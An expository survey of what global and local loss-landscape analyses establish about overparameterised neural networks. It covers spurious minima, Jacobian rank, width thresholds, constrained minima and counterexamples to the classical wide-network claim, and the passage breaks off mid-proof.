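# What Global and Local Analyses of the Loss Landscape Establish about Overparameterised Neural Networks

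## The training problem and the terms needed to describe its landscape

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs on a set of examples come close to known answers, the labels. A loss function measures the mismatch as a single number, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction of steepest decrease. The loss landscape is the graph of the loss over all possible weights. It is a single bowl for a linear model with squared loss, but it is not convex for a neural network, so gradient descent could stop far above the lowest point. In the worst case, finding the best weights is NP-hard even for very small networks. In practice, gradient methods often fit the training set perfectly, even with random labels, when the network is overparameterised, meaning it has at least as many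 weights as training examples. Landscape theory is an attempt to explain this, with global results about all possible weights and local results about the weights in a stated region.

### The network and its loss

Most of the theorems concern a network with one hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of m hidden neurons forms a weighted sum w_j·x and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

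f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

The hidden weights w_j number md and the outer weights v_j number m, which makes m(d + 1) in all. Some authors add a constant (a bias) inside each σ, and with it m further weights. Given n samples x_i with labels y_i, the training loss is

ℓ(w, v) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))², with i running from 1 to n.

Many papers divide the loss by n, which rescales the landscape without moving its minima. But freezing the outer weights and training only the hidden ones restricts the landscape to a slice of the full one, and a minimum of that slice need not be a minimum of the full landscape.

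Five activations recur in the theorems.

| Activation | σ(z) | Relevant property |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Kink at zero, flat for negative z |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | Smooth, increasing, between 0 and 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + e^z) | Smooth version of ReLU |
| Swish (or SiLU) | z/(1 + e^(−z)) | Smooth, but dips below zero, so not monotone |
| Quadratic | z² | A polynomial, convenient for algebra |

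Many proofs require an analytic activation, one that equals its power series near every point. Every activation in the table except ReLU is analytic. With the quadratic activation, the network computes a quadratic form in x, which has only d(d + 1)/2 free coefficients however many neurons the network has.

### Critical points and minima

The standard definitions given in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) are easiest to see on losses with one or two weights. One of the paper's toy examples is (vw − 1)², the loss of a single neuron without an activation function on a single sample.

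- A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. The loss (vw − 1)² has one at (v, w) = (0, 0) and one at every point with vw = 1.
- A global minimum is a point whose loss no other point undercuts, such as (1, 1) in the same example.
- A local minimum is a point with no lower loss nearby. With a ReLU neuron the loss becomes (1 − v·max(0, w))², which equals 1 at (1, −1) and everywhere close to it, so (1, −1) is a local minimum.
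- A strict local minimum has lower loss than every other point nearby, as w = 1 does for (w − 1)².
- A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. At (0, 0) the loss (vw − 1)² falls along the line v = w and rises along v = −w.

The ReLU example is also a spurious, or bad, local minimum, because its loss is 1 while (1, 1) has loss 0. It is not strict, because it lies on a plateau. The global minimum (1, 1) is not strict either, because the whole curve vw = 1 has loss 0. More generally, a ReLU network with both layers trained has no strict local minima, good or bad, because multiplying w_j by a positive number and dividing v_j by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A theorem that excludes only strict bad minima is therefore of little use for such networks. This is one reason the theory of wide networks uses the notions of bad basin and spurious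 valley.

### The feature matrix and the Jacobian

Two matrices describe how the outputs on the training samples depend on the weights. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines both for this network. The n by m feature matrix Φ has σ(w_j·x_i) in row i and column j, so the vector of outputs is Φv. The n by md Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the hidden weights. Row i of J consists of m blocks of length d, and block j is v_j σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i.

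A small case makes the sizes concrete. Take two samples, two neurons and two input dimensions, with the quadratic activation, so that σ′(z) = 2z. Let x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (1, 1), w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and v = (1, −1). Three of the four weighted sums w_j·x_i equal 1, and w_2·x_1 equals 0. Hence

```
Φ = | 1  0 |        J = | 2  0   0   0 |
    | 1  1 |            | 2  2  −2  −2 |
```

Both matrices have rank 2, the number of samples. The outputs are Φv = (1, 0). If the labels are (1, 1), the residual f − y is (0, −1) and the loss is ½.

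The gradient is Jᵀ(f − y) for the hidden weights and Φᵀ(f − y) for the outer ones. In the example the hidden part is (−2, −2, 2, 2), so the point is not critical. More generally, when J has rank n, Jᵀ(f − y) is zero only if f = y, so every critical point with such a Jacobian fits the labels exactly. This can fail when J has lower rank. If all six weights in the example are zero, both matrices and the gradient are zero but the loss is 1, even though the original hidden weights with v = (1, 0) fit the labels exactly.

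Sun and colleagues differentiate with respect to all weights instead, which appends the columns of Φ to J. The neural tangent kernel is the n by n product of the Jacobian with its transpose. It is invertible exactly when the Jacobian has rank n, and convergence proofs usually track its smallest eigenvalue, which is about 2.8 for the J above.

Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, showed that for analytic activations that are not polynomials, Φ has rank min{m, n} and J has rank min{md, n}, for all data and weights outside a set of measure zero. So J can reach full rank n with n/d neurons, whereas Φ needs n. For the quadratic activation, neither rank can exceed d(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients counted earlier.

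### Counting neurons and counting weights

Each hidden neuron has d hidden weights, so a threshold stated in neurons is d times smaller than the same threshold stated in weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network with n neurons, a common reference size in the theory, has nd hidden weights, and that overparameterisation measured in weights begins near n/d neurons. If n = 1,000 and d = 100, a network with n neurons has 100,000 hidden weights, while overparameterisation begins near 10 neurons.

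Ten neurons have 1,000 hidden weights, one per sample. A smooth network with fewer neurons cannot fit arbitrary labels, because Sard's theorem implies that a smooth map from a lower-dimensional space into a higher-dimensional one covers only a set of measure zero. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, uses the theorem to show that a network of any depth with continuously differentiable activations and fewer weights than samples can fit only a measure-zero set of label vectors. Nine neurons have 909 weights, including the outer ones, which is too few for 1,000 samples.

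Madden and Thrampoulidis proved that a network with biases, an even number of neurons and md ≥ 2n can match every label vector for almost every set of inputs, so twenty neurons, or m = 2n/d, are enough. The theorem on constrained training of narrow networks requires the same width. Widths from 10 to 19 lie between the necessary and the sufficient condition, and the threshold is probably close to the lower end of that range. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied a network linearised around random hidden weights, with inputs drawn from a sphere, and proved that it can fit any labels once md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with d = 20, the training error fell sharply to zero as md/n passed 1.

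A network is wide when m ≥ n, which in the example means at least 1,000 neurons and 100,000 hidden weights. Φ can then have rank n, in which case the outer weights alone can fit any labels while the hidden weights stay at their starting values. A narrow network has fewer than n neurons, but it can still have more weights than samples. With 500 neurons, the example network has 50 hidden weights per sample.

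Proofs that gradient descent reaches a perfect fit have mostly required much larger networks. The usual argument starts from random weights at which J has rank n, then uses large width to keep the weights close enough to their starting values that J retains that rank. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved this for smooth activations with md of order n², training only the hidden layer. For ReLU they needed √(md) of order n²/d. An earlier proof for ReLU networks, by Du and colleagues, needed n⁶ neurons. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, list the n⁶ and the n² in one column, although the first counts neurons and the second counts weights. Their own theorem covers training both layers of a network with smooth activations and requires of order n^(3/2) weights. Taken literally,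 that is about 316 neurons in the example, which is below n, but the order of growth omits constants and logarithms, so 316 is not a reliable width.

| Condition | Neurons | Hidden weights | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = n/d | 10 | 1,000 | Hidden weights equal samples |
| m = 2n/d | 20 | 2,000 | Smooth networks can fit any labels |
| m = n | 1,000 | 100,000 | Wide network |
| md = n² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Convergence proof, smooth activation (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi) |
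| √(md) = n²/d | 1,000,000 | 10⁸ | Convergence proof, ReLU (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi) |
| m = n⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | Convergence proof, ReLU (Du and colleagues) |

The last three rows set all unknown constants to one. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) add noise to the training and no longer need the weights to stay near their starting point, but their theorem still requires a width of order n², up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the data. These conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi report that gradient descent in their experiments succeeds once md exceeds n by a constant factor.

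With several hidden layers, the gap between the number of neurons and the number of parameters is even larger, because two neighbouring layers of √n neurons have n weights between them. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) obtains a well-conditioned tangent kernel with roughly √n neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 samples, √n is about 32.

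### The lowest possible loss and the loss an algorithm reaches

The capacity theorems above only state that suitable weights exist. Whether gradient descent finds them is a separate matter, and the loss at the end of training accordingly has two parts. The representation error is the lowest loss the network can attain with any weights. The optimisation error is the distance from there up to the loss that the algorithm reached. (A third part, the generalisation error, concerns unseen data, and Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, sets it apart from the other two.)

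Either part can be zero while the other is not. A quadratic network gives the same output for x and −x, so if these two inputs carry the labels 0 and 1, its lowest possible loss is ¼, reached by outputting ½ for both. Neither more neurons nor a better algorithm can reduce this loss. In the two-neuron example, a perfect fit exists, but gradient descent started with all weights at zero never moves and keeps a loss of 1.

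Landscape analysis concerns only part of the optimisation error. Sun and colleagues divide this error into the loss that an algorithm would still remove if it ran forever and the excess that would remain even then. The first part depends on speed and step sizes. The second depends on where the algorithm can converge, and it is zero if the algorithm converges to a local minimum and every local minimum is global. The global minimum itself may still be high, so a theorem that rules out spurious minima does not by itself guarantee a good fit.

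### Training loss and expected loss

Some theorems replace the sum over n samples by an average over a whole distribution of inputs. The labels then need a source, and the usual choice is a planted (or teacher) network, a fixed network whose outputs serve as the labels. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse the expected loss

L(w) = E ½ (Σ_j max(0, w_j·x) − Σ_k max(0, u_k·x))²,

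where x has a standard Gaussian distribution, the planted network has r neurons with fixed weights u_k, and all outer weights equal 1. If m is at least r, copying the planted weights and setting any spare neurons to zero gives a loss of zero. The representation error is therefore zero by construction, and any local minimum with positive loss is spurious.

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, label n random samples with a planted network but study the ordinary training loss rather than an expected loss. They call a network overparameterised when it has at least as many hidden weights as samples, md ≥ n. Safran and Shamir use the word for a network with more neurons than the planted one, m > r, as does *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026). Neither condition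 implies the other. With d = 100 and a planted network of 10 neurons, a network of 12 neurons trained on a million samples meets the second condition but has only 1,200 hidden weights, far fewer than the number of samples. A network of 10 neurons trained on 500 samples has two hidden weights per sample but no more neurons than the planted network. The condition md ≥ n has no meaning under an expected loss, because a continuous distribution acts like an infinite sample.

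For any fixed weights, the training loss divided by n approaches the expected loss as n grows, but at finite n the two landscapes can differ greatly. When there are more weights than samples, the training loss is usually zero at many points where the network matches the planted network only on the n samples, so the expected loss at those points is positive. Safran and Shamir therefore note that neither the positive nor the negative theorems about finite datasets apply to their problem.

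## How a global claim differs from a local one

Every landscape theorem holds for a particular set of weights, datasets, activations and widths. The theorem is global if its set of weights includes all weights of the unconstrained training problem, and local if it includes only a stated region, such as a ball around the initial weights. This region can be unbounded, as in a theorem about all networks with non-negative outer weights.

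A very small network can illustrate both kinds of result. It has one neuron with the quadratic activation and one training sample, x = 1 with label y = 1. The output is v w², and the loss, without the usual factor ½, is

ℓ(v, w) = (1 − v w²)².

### The landscape of one quadratic neuron

The Jacobian of the output with respect to v and w is (w², 2vw). The gradient of the loss is −2(1 − v w²) times this Jacobian, so at a critical point either v w² = 1 or the Jacobian is zero, which happens only when w = 0.

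Every critical point with w ≠ 0 therefore has v w² = 1 and loss 0, so it is a global minimum. This is the one-sample case of the full-rank argument.

When w = 0, the output v w² is 0 and the loss is 1 for every v, but the type of critical point depends on the sign of v. If v is negative, it stays negative within a distance |v| of the point, so v w² is at most 0 there and the loss is at least 1. For instance, the loss at (v, w) = (−1, 0.1) is 1.01² ≈ 1.02. The point (−1, 0) is therefore a local minimum. It is spurious because (1, 1) has loss 0, and it is not strict because the loss is 1 everywhere on the line w = 0. If v is positive, the point is a local maximum. For example, the loss at (1, 0.1) is 0.99² ≈ 0.98, and no point close to (1, 0) has a loss above 1.

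| Critical points | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| v w² = 1 | 0 | Global minimum |
| w = 0, v < 0 | 1 | Spurious local minimum, not strict |
| w = 0, v = 0 | 1 | Saddle point |
| w = 0, v > 0 | 1 | Local maximum, not strict |

### Why "no spurious local minima" is a global claim

Whether a point is a local minimum depends only on the losses close to it. The claim that a loss has no spurious local minima is nevertheless global. It means that for all weights (v, w), if (v, w) is a local minimum, then no other weights have a lower loss. The claim therefore covers every point, and it concerns how the loss at each local minimum compares with the loss everywhere else.

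To show that the one-neuron loss has a spurious minimum, it was enough to examine a small disc around (−1, 0) and identify one point with lower loss, (1, 1). Proving that a loss on the plane has no spurious minimum requires checking every critical point.

The logical relations between global and local results follow from this.

- If every local minimum of the loss is global, the same is true of the local minima in any open region, meaning a region without its boundary.
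- A single spurious minimum anywhere refutes the global claim.
- A local result that excludes spurious minima from a region is compatible with spurious minima outside it.

In the example, the global claim is false, but all the spurious minima lie on the line w = 0, which has zero area. The half-planes w > 0 and w < 0 contain none. A result can therefore hold for almost all weights and still fail globally. This matters because the Jacobian of a smooth network typically has full rank for almost all weights, but the bad minima may lie exactly where it does not.

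A local result can also be vacuously true. Every local minimum in the quadrant with w > 0 and v < 0 is global only because the quadrant has no critical points. A theorem that excludes bad minima from a region is useful only with some assurance that the region contains a good solution and that training stays inside it. Sun and colleagues consider results about a subset of the weights to be of limited interest on their own, because an algorithm may leave the subset. In the example, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) can start in the quadrant and approach a spurious minimum on its edge.

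Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix on related work. For narrow networks, they cite positive global results that require a quadratic activation or special data, such as linearly separable data. They also cite a negative result, that strict spurious minima exist for certain other activations. They write that these papers "discuss global landscape of unconstrained problems, while we discuss local landscape". Their theorem applies to the region where the hidden weights lie in a sufficiently small ball around a particular random starting point and the outer weights are all non-zero. Under the theorem, this region contains a perfect fit, and every critical point in it is a perfect fit. Bad local minima may still exist elsewhere, as they note in a remark on the theorem, so their positive result does not contradict the negative one.

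Some theorems restrict the weights by a condition on the minima instead of by naming a region. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove such a theorem for tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs along a tree by maps that are linear in each input separately. They show that every local minimum meeting a minimum-norm condition is global, for every target that the network can represent. An analogous condition for the quadratic neuron would be that no smaller weights compute the same function. The spurious minimum (−1, 0) fails this condition because (0, 0) also outputs 0 for every input. The point (0, 0) meets the condition, but it is a saddle point and not a minimum. The claim that every local minimum is global is true for this neuron if it covers only minima that meet the condition, and false otherwise.

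Furman and colleagues prove a weaker property that holds for all weights, without the minimum-norm condition. From any non-optimal point, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The one-neuron loss also has this property. From (−1, 0), one can move along the line w = 0 to (1, 0) at a constant loss of 1, and then to (1, 1) while the loss falls to 0. A landscape can therefore have spurious minima with no barrier around them, so anyone stating a global result has to specify whether it excludes spurious minima or barriers.

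### Data, activation and width

The data require the same care. For a sample (x, y), the one-neuron loss is (y − v w² x²)². If x and y are both non-zero, every point with w = 0 and v of the opposite sign to y is a spurious minimum with loss y². If y = 0, every critical point has loss 0. If x = 0, the loss is the same for all weights, so every point is a global minimum. The datasets without spurious minima therefore form two lines in the (x, y) plane, which have zero area.

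In the usual terminology, this means that spurious minima exist for generic data. A property holds for generic data if the exceptions have measure zero, the higher-dimensional equivalent of zero area. How a positive claim treats inputs and labels determines what it takes to refute it.

| Claim: no spurious minima for | Sufficient to refute it |
|---|---|
| All inputs and all labels | One dataset |
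| Generic inputs and all labels | A positive measure of inputs, each with at least one bad choice of labels |
| Generic inputs and generic labels | A positive measure of inputs, each with a positive measure of bad labels |

This distinction is central to a dispute about wide networks. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, set out to refute a classical claim about generic inputs and all labels, so they could choose labels to suit the inputs. The labels in their most general theorem on smooth activations form a set of measure zero, which leaves open whether spurious minima disappear for generic labels. A separate theorem settles this for one family of sigmoid networks by showing that spurious minima exist for a positive measure of labels. That set may still be a small fraction of all labels, so the theorem does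 not show that spurious minima are typical.

Whether the loss has spurious minima also depends on the activation. Adding 1 to the quadratic activation changes the one-neuron loss to (1 − v(w² + 1))² and the Jacobian to (w² + 1, 2vw). This Jacobian is never zero, so every critical point is a global minimum. Ding and colleagues show that, for one neuron, one sample with non-zero x and y, and a continuous activation σ, the loss has no spurious minima if and only if σ is non-zero at all of its local minima and maxima. Of the five activations introduced earlier, ReLU and the quadratic activation violate this condition. Sigmoid and softplus satisfy it because they are never zero, and swish satisfies it because it is increasing where it crosses zero.

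A claim about every activation in a class is false if it fails for one of them. Ding and colleagues initially conjectured that wide networks with strictly increasing smooth activations have no spurious minima for generic data. They proved this for one and two samples, but those small cases did not establish the general claim. The argument failed with three samples and three neurons, and that failure led them to counterexamples for almost all activations. They note that no theorem can establish spurious minima for every activation, because networks with a linear activation have none.

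Greater width does not necessarily remove spurious minima either. With m quadratic neurons and the same sample, the loss is (1 − Σ_j v_j w_j²)². For any m, every point where all w_j are zero and all v_j are negative is a spurious minimum, by the same argument as for one neuron.

### Minima created by a constraint

Forcing the weights to stay in the good region, as a way to turn a local result into a training method, replaces the original problem with a constrained one, which can have minima that the original lacks. This does not happen in an open region, because every point has a small ball around it that lies inside the region. A point on the boundary of a closed region, however, is compared only with nearby points in the region, so it can be a local minimum of the constrained problem even if points just outside have lower loss.

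The standard first-order test for such problems uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Suppose the weights θ must satisfy the inequalities g_j(θ) ≤ 0. A permitted point θ is a KKT point if there are numbers λ_j ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

−∇ℓ(θ) = Σ_j λ_j ∇g_j(θ), and λ_j g_j(θ) = 0 for every j.

The condition λ_j g_j(θ) = 0 makes the multiplier zero for every constraint whose boundary does not contain θ. In the interior, all multipliers are therefore zero, and a KKT point is an ordinary critical point. At a KKT point on the boundary, the gradient can be non-zero, but the direction of steepest descent must then be a combination of the outward normals of the constraints whose boundaries contain the point.

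Farina's (2025) MIT lecture notes, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, show that every minimiser is a KKT point when the constraints are linear, as they are for a box. The same is true for a ball, because it is convex and has interior points. If the region narrows to a cusp, a minimiser can fail to be a KKT point. A KKT point need not be a minimum.

Now restrict the quadratic neuron to the box 0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. In this box v w² is at most 0.25, so the loss is lowest where v w² is largest, at the corner (v, w) = (1, 0.5). The loss there is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625, although the unconstrained minimum is 0. The Jacobian at the corner is (0.25, 1), and the direction of steepest descent is

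−∇ℓ = 2 · 0.75 · (0.25, 1) = (0.375, 1.5).

Both components are positive and point out of the box. The constraints v − 1 ≤ 0 and w − 0.5 ≤ 0 have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the multipliers are 0.375 and 1.5. The corner is the only KKT point in the box.

The Jacobian is non-zero throughout this box, yet the constrained minimum has a positive loss because the box contains no perfect fit. The full-rank argument assumes a zero gradient, so it does not apply at the corner, where the gradient is non-zero. Extending the range of v to 4 would include the point (4, 0.5), where v w² = 1 and the loss is 0.

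A constraint can create a bad minimum even in a region that contains a perfect fit. The larger box −0.5 ≤ w ≤ 2, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 includes the global minimum (1, 1). At its corner (1, −0.5), the loss is again 0.5625, and every small permitted move reduces v w² and so raises the loss. The corner is therefore a strict local minimum of the constrained problem, though the unconstrained loss has no spurious minima with v ≥ 0. The box also contains KKT points that are not minima, such as (0.5, 0), which is a local maximum.

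Zhang and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they constrained the hidden weights to a ball during otherwise ordinary training. The method failed to find a low loss when both the ball and the network were small. They suggest that either the ball contained no global minimum or the algorithm reached a bad minimum on the boundary. The two boxes show that either can happen even with one neuron.

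Freezing weights has a similar effect. If v is fixed at −1 and only w is trained, the loss becomes (1 + w²)², whose only minimum is at w = 0. The spurious minimum of the full problem is now a strict global minimum of the restricted problem, still with loss 1.

### Questions to put to a landscape theorem

What a theorem establishes depends on which weights, data, activation, width and loss it covers, and on whether it asserts that spurious minima exist or that they are absent. Two theorems in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) show why all of these details matter. In both, a planted network generates the labels. One theorem concerns networks with a linear skip connection, a trained term b·x added to the output, and the other concerns the same networks without it.

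| Question | With the linear term | Without the linear term |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Non-negative outer weights, non-zero hidden weight vectors | One minimum at each width, with positive outer weights |
| Data | Gaussian inputs; any planted network with positive outer weights and hidden weight vectors in one plane | Gaussian inputs in two dimensions; one particular planted network with three neurons |
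| Activation | ReLU | ReLU |
| Width | At least that of the planted network | Every width from three upwards |
| Loss | Expected squared loss | Expected squared loss |
| Spurious minima | Absent | Present |

The theorem without the linear term refutes the idea that enough width removes the spurious minima for every planted network, but it does not show that they persist for most planted networks. The theorem with the linear term is local because it leaves out minima with negative outer weights. Zimmermann and colleagues define a minimum "in a subset" as a minimum over all weights that lies in the subset, so their theorem does not cover extra minima that might appear if a training method forced the outer weights to stay non-negative.

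The result is even more limited for the training loss on a finite sample. Zimmermann and colleagues rule out only those positive-loss minima that are lowest within a ball of a radius fixed in advance, and only if the sample approximates the Gaussian distribution closely enough for that radius. Whether the training loss has other spurious minima with non-negative outer weights remains open.

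## Global results for wide networks

Wide networks (m ≥ n) can have spurious local minima, although for decades the accepted global result was that they have none. Weaker statements about basins and valleys have replaced that result.

*Optimal Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bianchini and Gori, 1996) reviewed the theory of local minima in network training. One of the major results it covered was that a one-hidden-layer network with enough neurons has no spurious minima. According to Sun and colleagues, researchers at the time regarded so many neurons as a restrictive assumption. Sun's 2019 survey reported that the proof was not rigorous and that width removes only bad basins. A year later, Sun and colleagues took it as established that deep linear networks have no spurious minima, whereas wide non-linear networks can have them. They proposed correcting the older claim to say that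 wide networks have no bad basins or spurious valleys.

### Deep linear networks

A linear network uses σ(z) = z in every layer, so it multiplies the input by a product of weight matrices, W_L ⋯ W_1. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is not jointly convex in the matrices. The smallest example is again (vw − 1)².

The first rigorous results were for linear networks. In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that every critical point of a linear network with one hidden layer and squared loss is a global minimum or a saddle, under mild conditions on the data and the width. Kawaguchi extended this to any depth in 2016. Sun and colleagues describe a simpler proof by Lu and Kawaguchi, which compares the layered problem with fitting a single matrix whose rank is at most the smallest layer width. Every local minimum of the layered problem has the same loss as some local minimum of the single-matrix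 problem, and every local minimum of the single-matrix problem is global. The proof assumes that the input matrix and the label matrix have full row rank, which requires at least as many samples as input dimensions.

Depth affects the saddles. Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele explain in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks* that with one hidden layer every saddle is strict, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue there. With two hidden layers, some saddles may not be strict. The loss (1 − xyz)² has a saddle at the origin where all second derivatives are zero, although the loss falls along the line x = y = z. Sun and colleagues use the same loss to show that an algorithm can fail to reach a global minimum even when the landscape has no spurious minima. Along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss decreases towards 1 as y grows without bound.

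In 2018 Laurent and von Brecht proved the linear result for every differentiable convex loss, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output layer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, is therefore too restrictive in limiting the result to squared loss and excluding cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

Linear networks offer little evidence about how width affects training. With squared loss, the theorem holds at every width, so it cannot explain why wide networks are easier to train than narrow ones.

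### The classical claim and the gap in its proof

The claim about width goes back to a 1995 paper by Yu and Chen. Every local minimum was supposed to be global for a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network with squared loss and m ≥ n, whatever the labels, as long as some input coordinate takes a different value on every sample.

Yu and Chen proved that the loss has what Sun and colleagues call Property PT, which means that an arbitrarily small perturbation from any point can reach the start of a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum. They inferred that the loss has no spurious minima. The inference fails because the perturbation may raise the loss slightly, and the path may have to go a long way before the loss falls below its original value.

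The quadratic neuron with loss (1 − v w²)² has both Property PT and spurious minima. Moving from the spurious minimum (v, w) = (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.1) raises the loss slightly above 1. Increasing v with w fixed at 0.1 then makes the loss (1 − 0.01v)² fall strictly until it reaches 0 at v = 100. The loss drops below 1 only once v is positive, which is more than a distance of 1 from the spurious minimum. The same two moves work from any other non-optimal point. Sun and colleagues give an equivalent example with the activation −(z − 1)²/8.

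### A counterexample at every width

The proof has a gap, and Ding and colleagues showed that the statement itself is false. Their theorem applies to networks of any depth that have biases and at least two neurons in the last hidden layer, under the following conditions.

- There are at least three samples, and d²/2 + 3d/2 < n.
- The activation is twice differentiable near some point a, and σ(a), σ′(a) and σ″(a) are all non-zero. Sigmoid, softplus and swish qualify.
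- The inputs are generic, and the labels are chosen to suit them.

With 1,000 samples, the first condition allows up to 43 input dimensions. With 100 input dimensions, it requires more than 5,150 samples.

An example with three samples shows how the construction works. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, 3 and 0, and the network has m sigmoid neurons with biases, so f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j x + b_j). If every w_j is 0, every b_j is −1 and every v_j is 1/(m σ(−1)) ≈ 3.72/m, the network outputs 1 on each sample, and its loss is ½(1 + 4 + 1) = 3.

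The sigmoid is convex for negative arguments. After any sufficiently small change of the weights, every neuron still has a negative argument on all three samples and a positive outer weight, so f is still convex between −1 and 1. The labels, however, have a peak in the middle. Write the new outputs as 1 + g₁, 1 + g₂ and 1 + g₃. Convexity means that g₁ − 2g₂ + g₃ ≥ 0, and the new loss is

3 + (g₁ − 2g₂ + g₃) + ½(g₁² + g₂² + g₃²) ≥ 3.

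The point is therefore a local minimum for any number of neurons. When m ≥ 3, the network can fit the three labels exactly with other weights, so the minimum is spurious.

Yu and Chen stated the classical claim for a network without biases, but it also covers networks with them. Adding a constant coordinate of 1 to every input turns the biases into ordinary weights, and the claim requires only that one coordinate differ between samples. A counterexample with biases therefore still disproves the claim.

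The minimum depends on an exact relation between labels and inputs. In the example, the labels have zero correlation with the inputs. If the third label changes from 0 to 0.1, the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is no longer zero, so this point is no longer a minimum. In higher dimensions, the residual must also be orthogonal to the products of different input coordinates. The suitable labels have measure zero because they must satisfy these equations.

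The separate theorem by Ding and colleagues, which concerns a positive measure of labels, covers sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs and m ≥ n > 5. They prove it by merging all the hidden neurons into one and showing that the one-neuron network has a strict local minimum. A strict minimum persists under small changes to the data, although its position shifts slightly. Splitting the neuron back into m neurons then gives a spurious minimum of the wide network.

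Spurious minima are much more common for ReLU and other activations that are linear on some interval. If every neuron's argument lies inside that interval on all samples, the network computes a linear function of the input plus a constant, and it still does after any small enough change to the weights. Weights that give the best such fit to the labels are therefore a local minimum. Its loss is positive unless such a function fits the labels exactly. Ding and colleagues prove that wide networks with these activations have spurious minima for almost every dataset with n > d + 1, provided every hidden layer is wider than the input.

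### Properties weaker than the absence of spurious minima

Four weaker or different properties can still hold. Their definitions assume that a global minimum exists.

- No strict bad minima: every strict local minimum is global.
- No bad basins: every compact set with strictly higher loss all around it contains a global minimum. Compact here means closed and bounded.
- No spurious valleys: for every level c, each connected piece of the set where the loss is at most c contains a global minimum.
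- Connected sublevel sets: for every c, the set where the loss is at most c is a single connected piece.

Each property in the list follows from the one below it. If a sublevel set is connected and not empty, its single piece contains the global minima, so there are no spurious valleys. A bad basin would contain a spurious valley, because a piece of the sublevel set at the level of the basin's lowest points would be trapped inside it. A strict bad minimum is a bad basin consisting of one point.

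The absence of spurious minima rules out bad basins, because the lowest point of a bad basin is a spurious minimum. Spurious valleys can still exist, because a valley can keep descending as the parameters go to infinity without reaching a lowest point. Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates this with functions that have exponential tails.

Four losses show that none of the implications can be reversed.

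| Loss | Spurious minima | Strict bad minima | Bad basins | Spurious valleys | Connected sublevel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (vw − 1)² | No | No | No | No | No |
| (1 − v w²)² | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Curve with one minimum at height 0 that rises to 2, then falls towards 1 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Curve with a minimum at height 0 and, beyond a hump, a flat floor at height 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

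At any level below 1, the sublevel set of (vw − 1)² has two pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each piece contains global minima, so neither is a spurious valley.

### The proof that wide networks have no bad basins

*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) proves that a fully connected network of any depth has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least n neurons. The activations only have to be continuous, and the loss must be convex in the network's output. As in the classical claim, some input coordinate must take a different value in every sample. The proof below is for one hidden layer and squared loss.

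In the first step, the hidden weights are fixed at values for which the feature matrix Φ has rank n. The loss ½‖Φv − y‖² is then convex in the outer weights v, and some v* satisfies Φv* = y. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from v to v*, the loss is (1 − t)² times its starting value, so any positive loss decreases strictly to zero along the line.

The second step shows that almost all hidden weights give rank n if σ is analytic and σ(0), σ′(0), …, σ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(0) are all non-zero. It is enough to consider n of the neurons. The determinant of their n by n feature matrix is an analytic function of the hidden weights, and the zeros of such a function either have measure zero or fill the whole space. Li and colleagues exclude the second possibility by induction on n. The induction hypothesis supplies weights for neurons 2 to n that make their n − 1 feature vectors linearly independent.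 If the determinant were zero for all weights, the feature vector of neuron 1 would always lie in the space that these vectors span. Its derivatives with respect to the weights would lie there too. Let s_1, …, s_n be the distinct values of the special input coordinate. At w_1 = 0, the k-th derivative with respect to the corresponding weight is

σ⁽ᵏ⁾(0) · (s_1ᵏ, …, s_nᵏ), for k = 0, …, n − 1.

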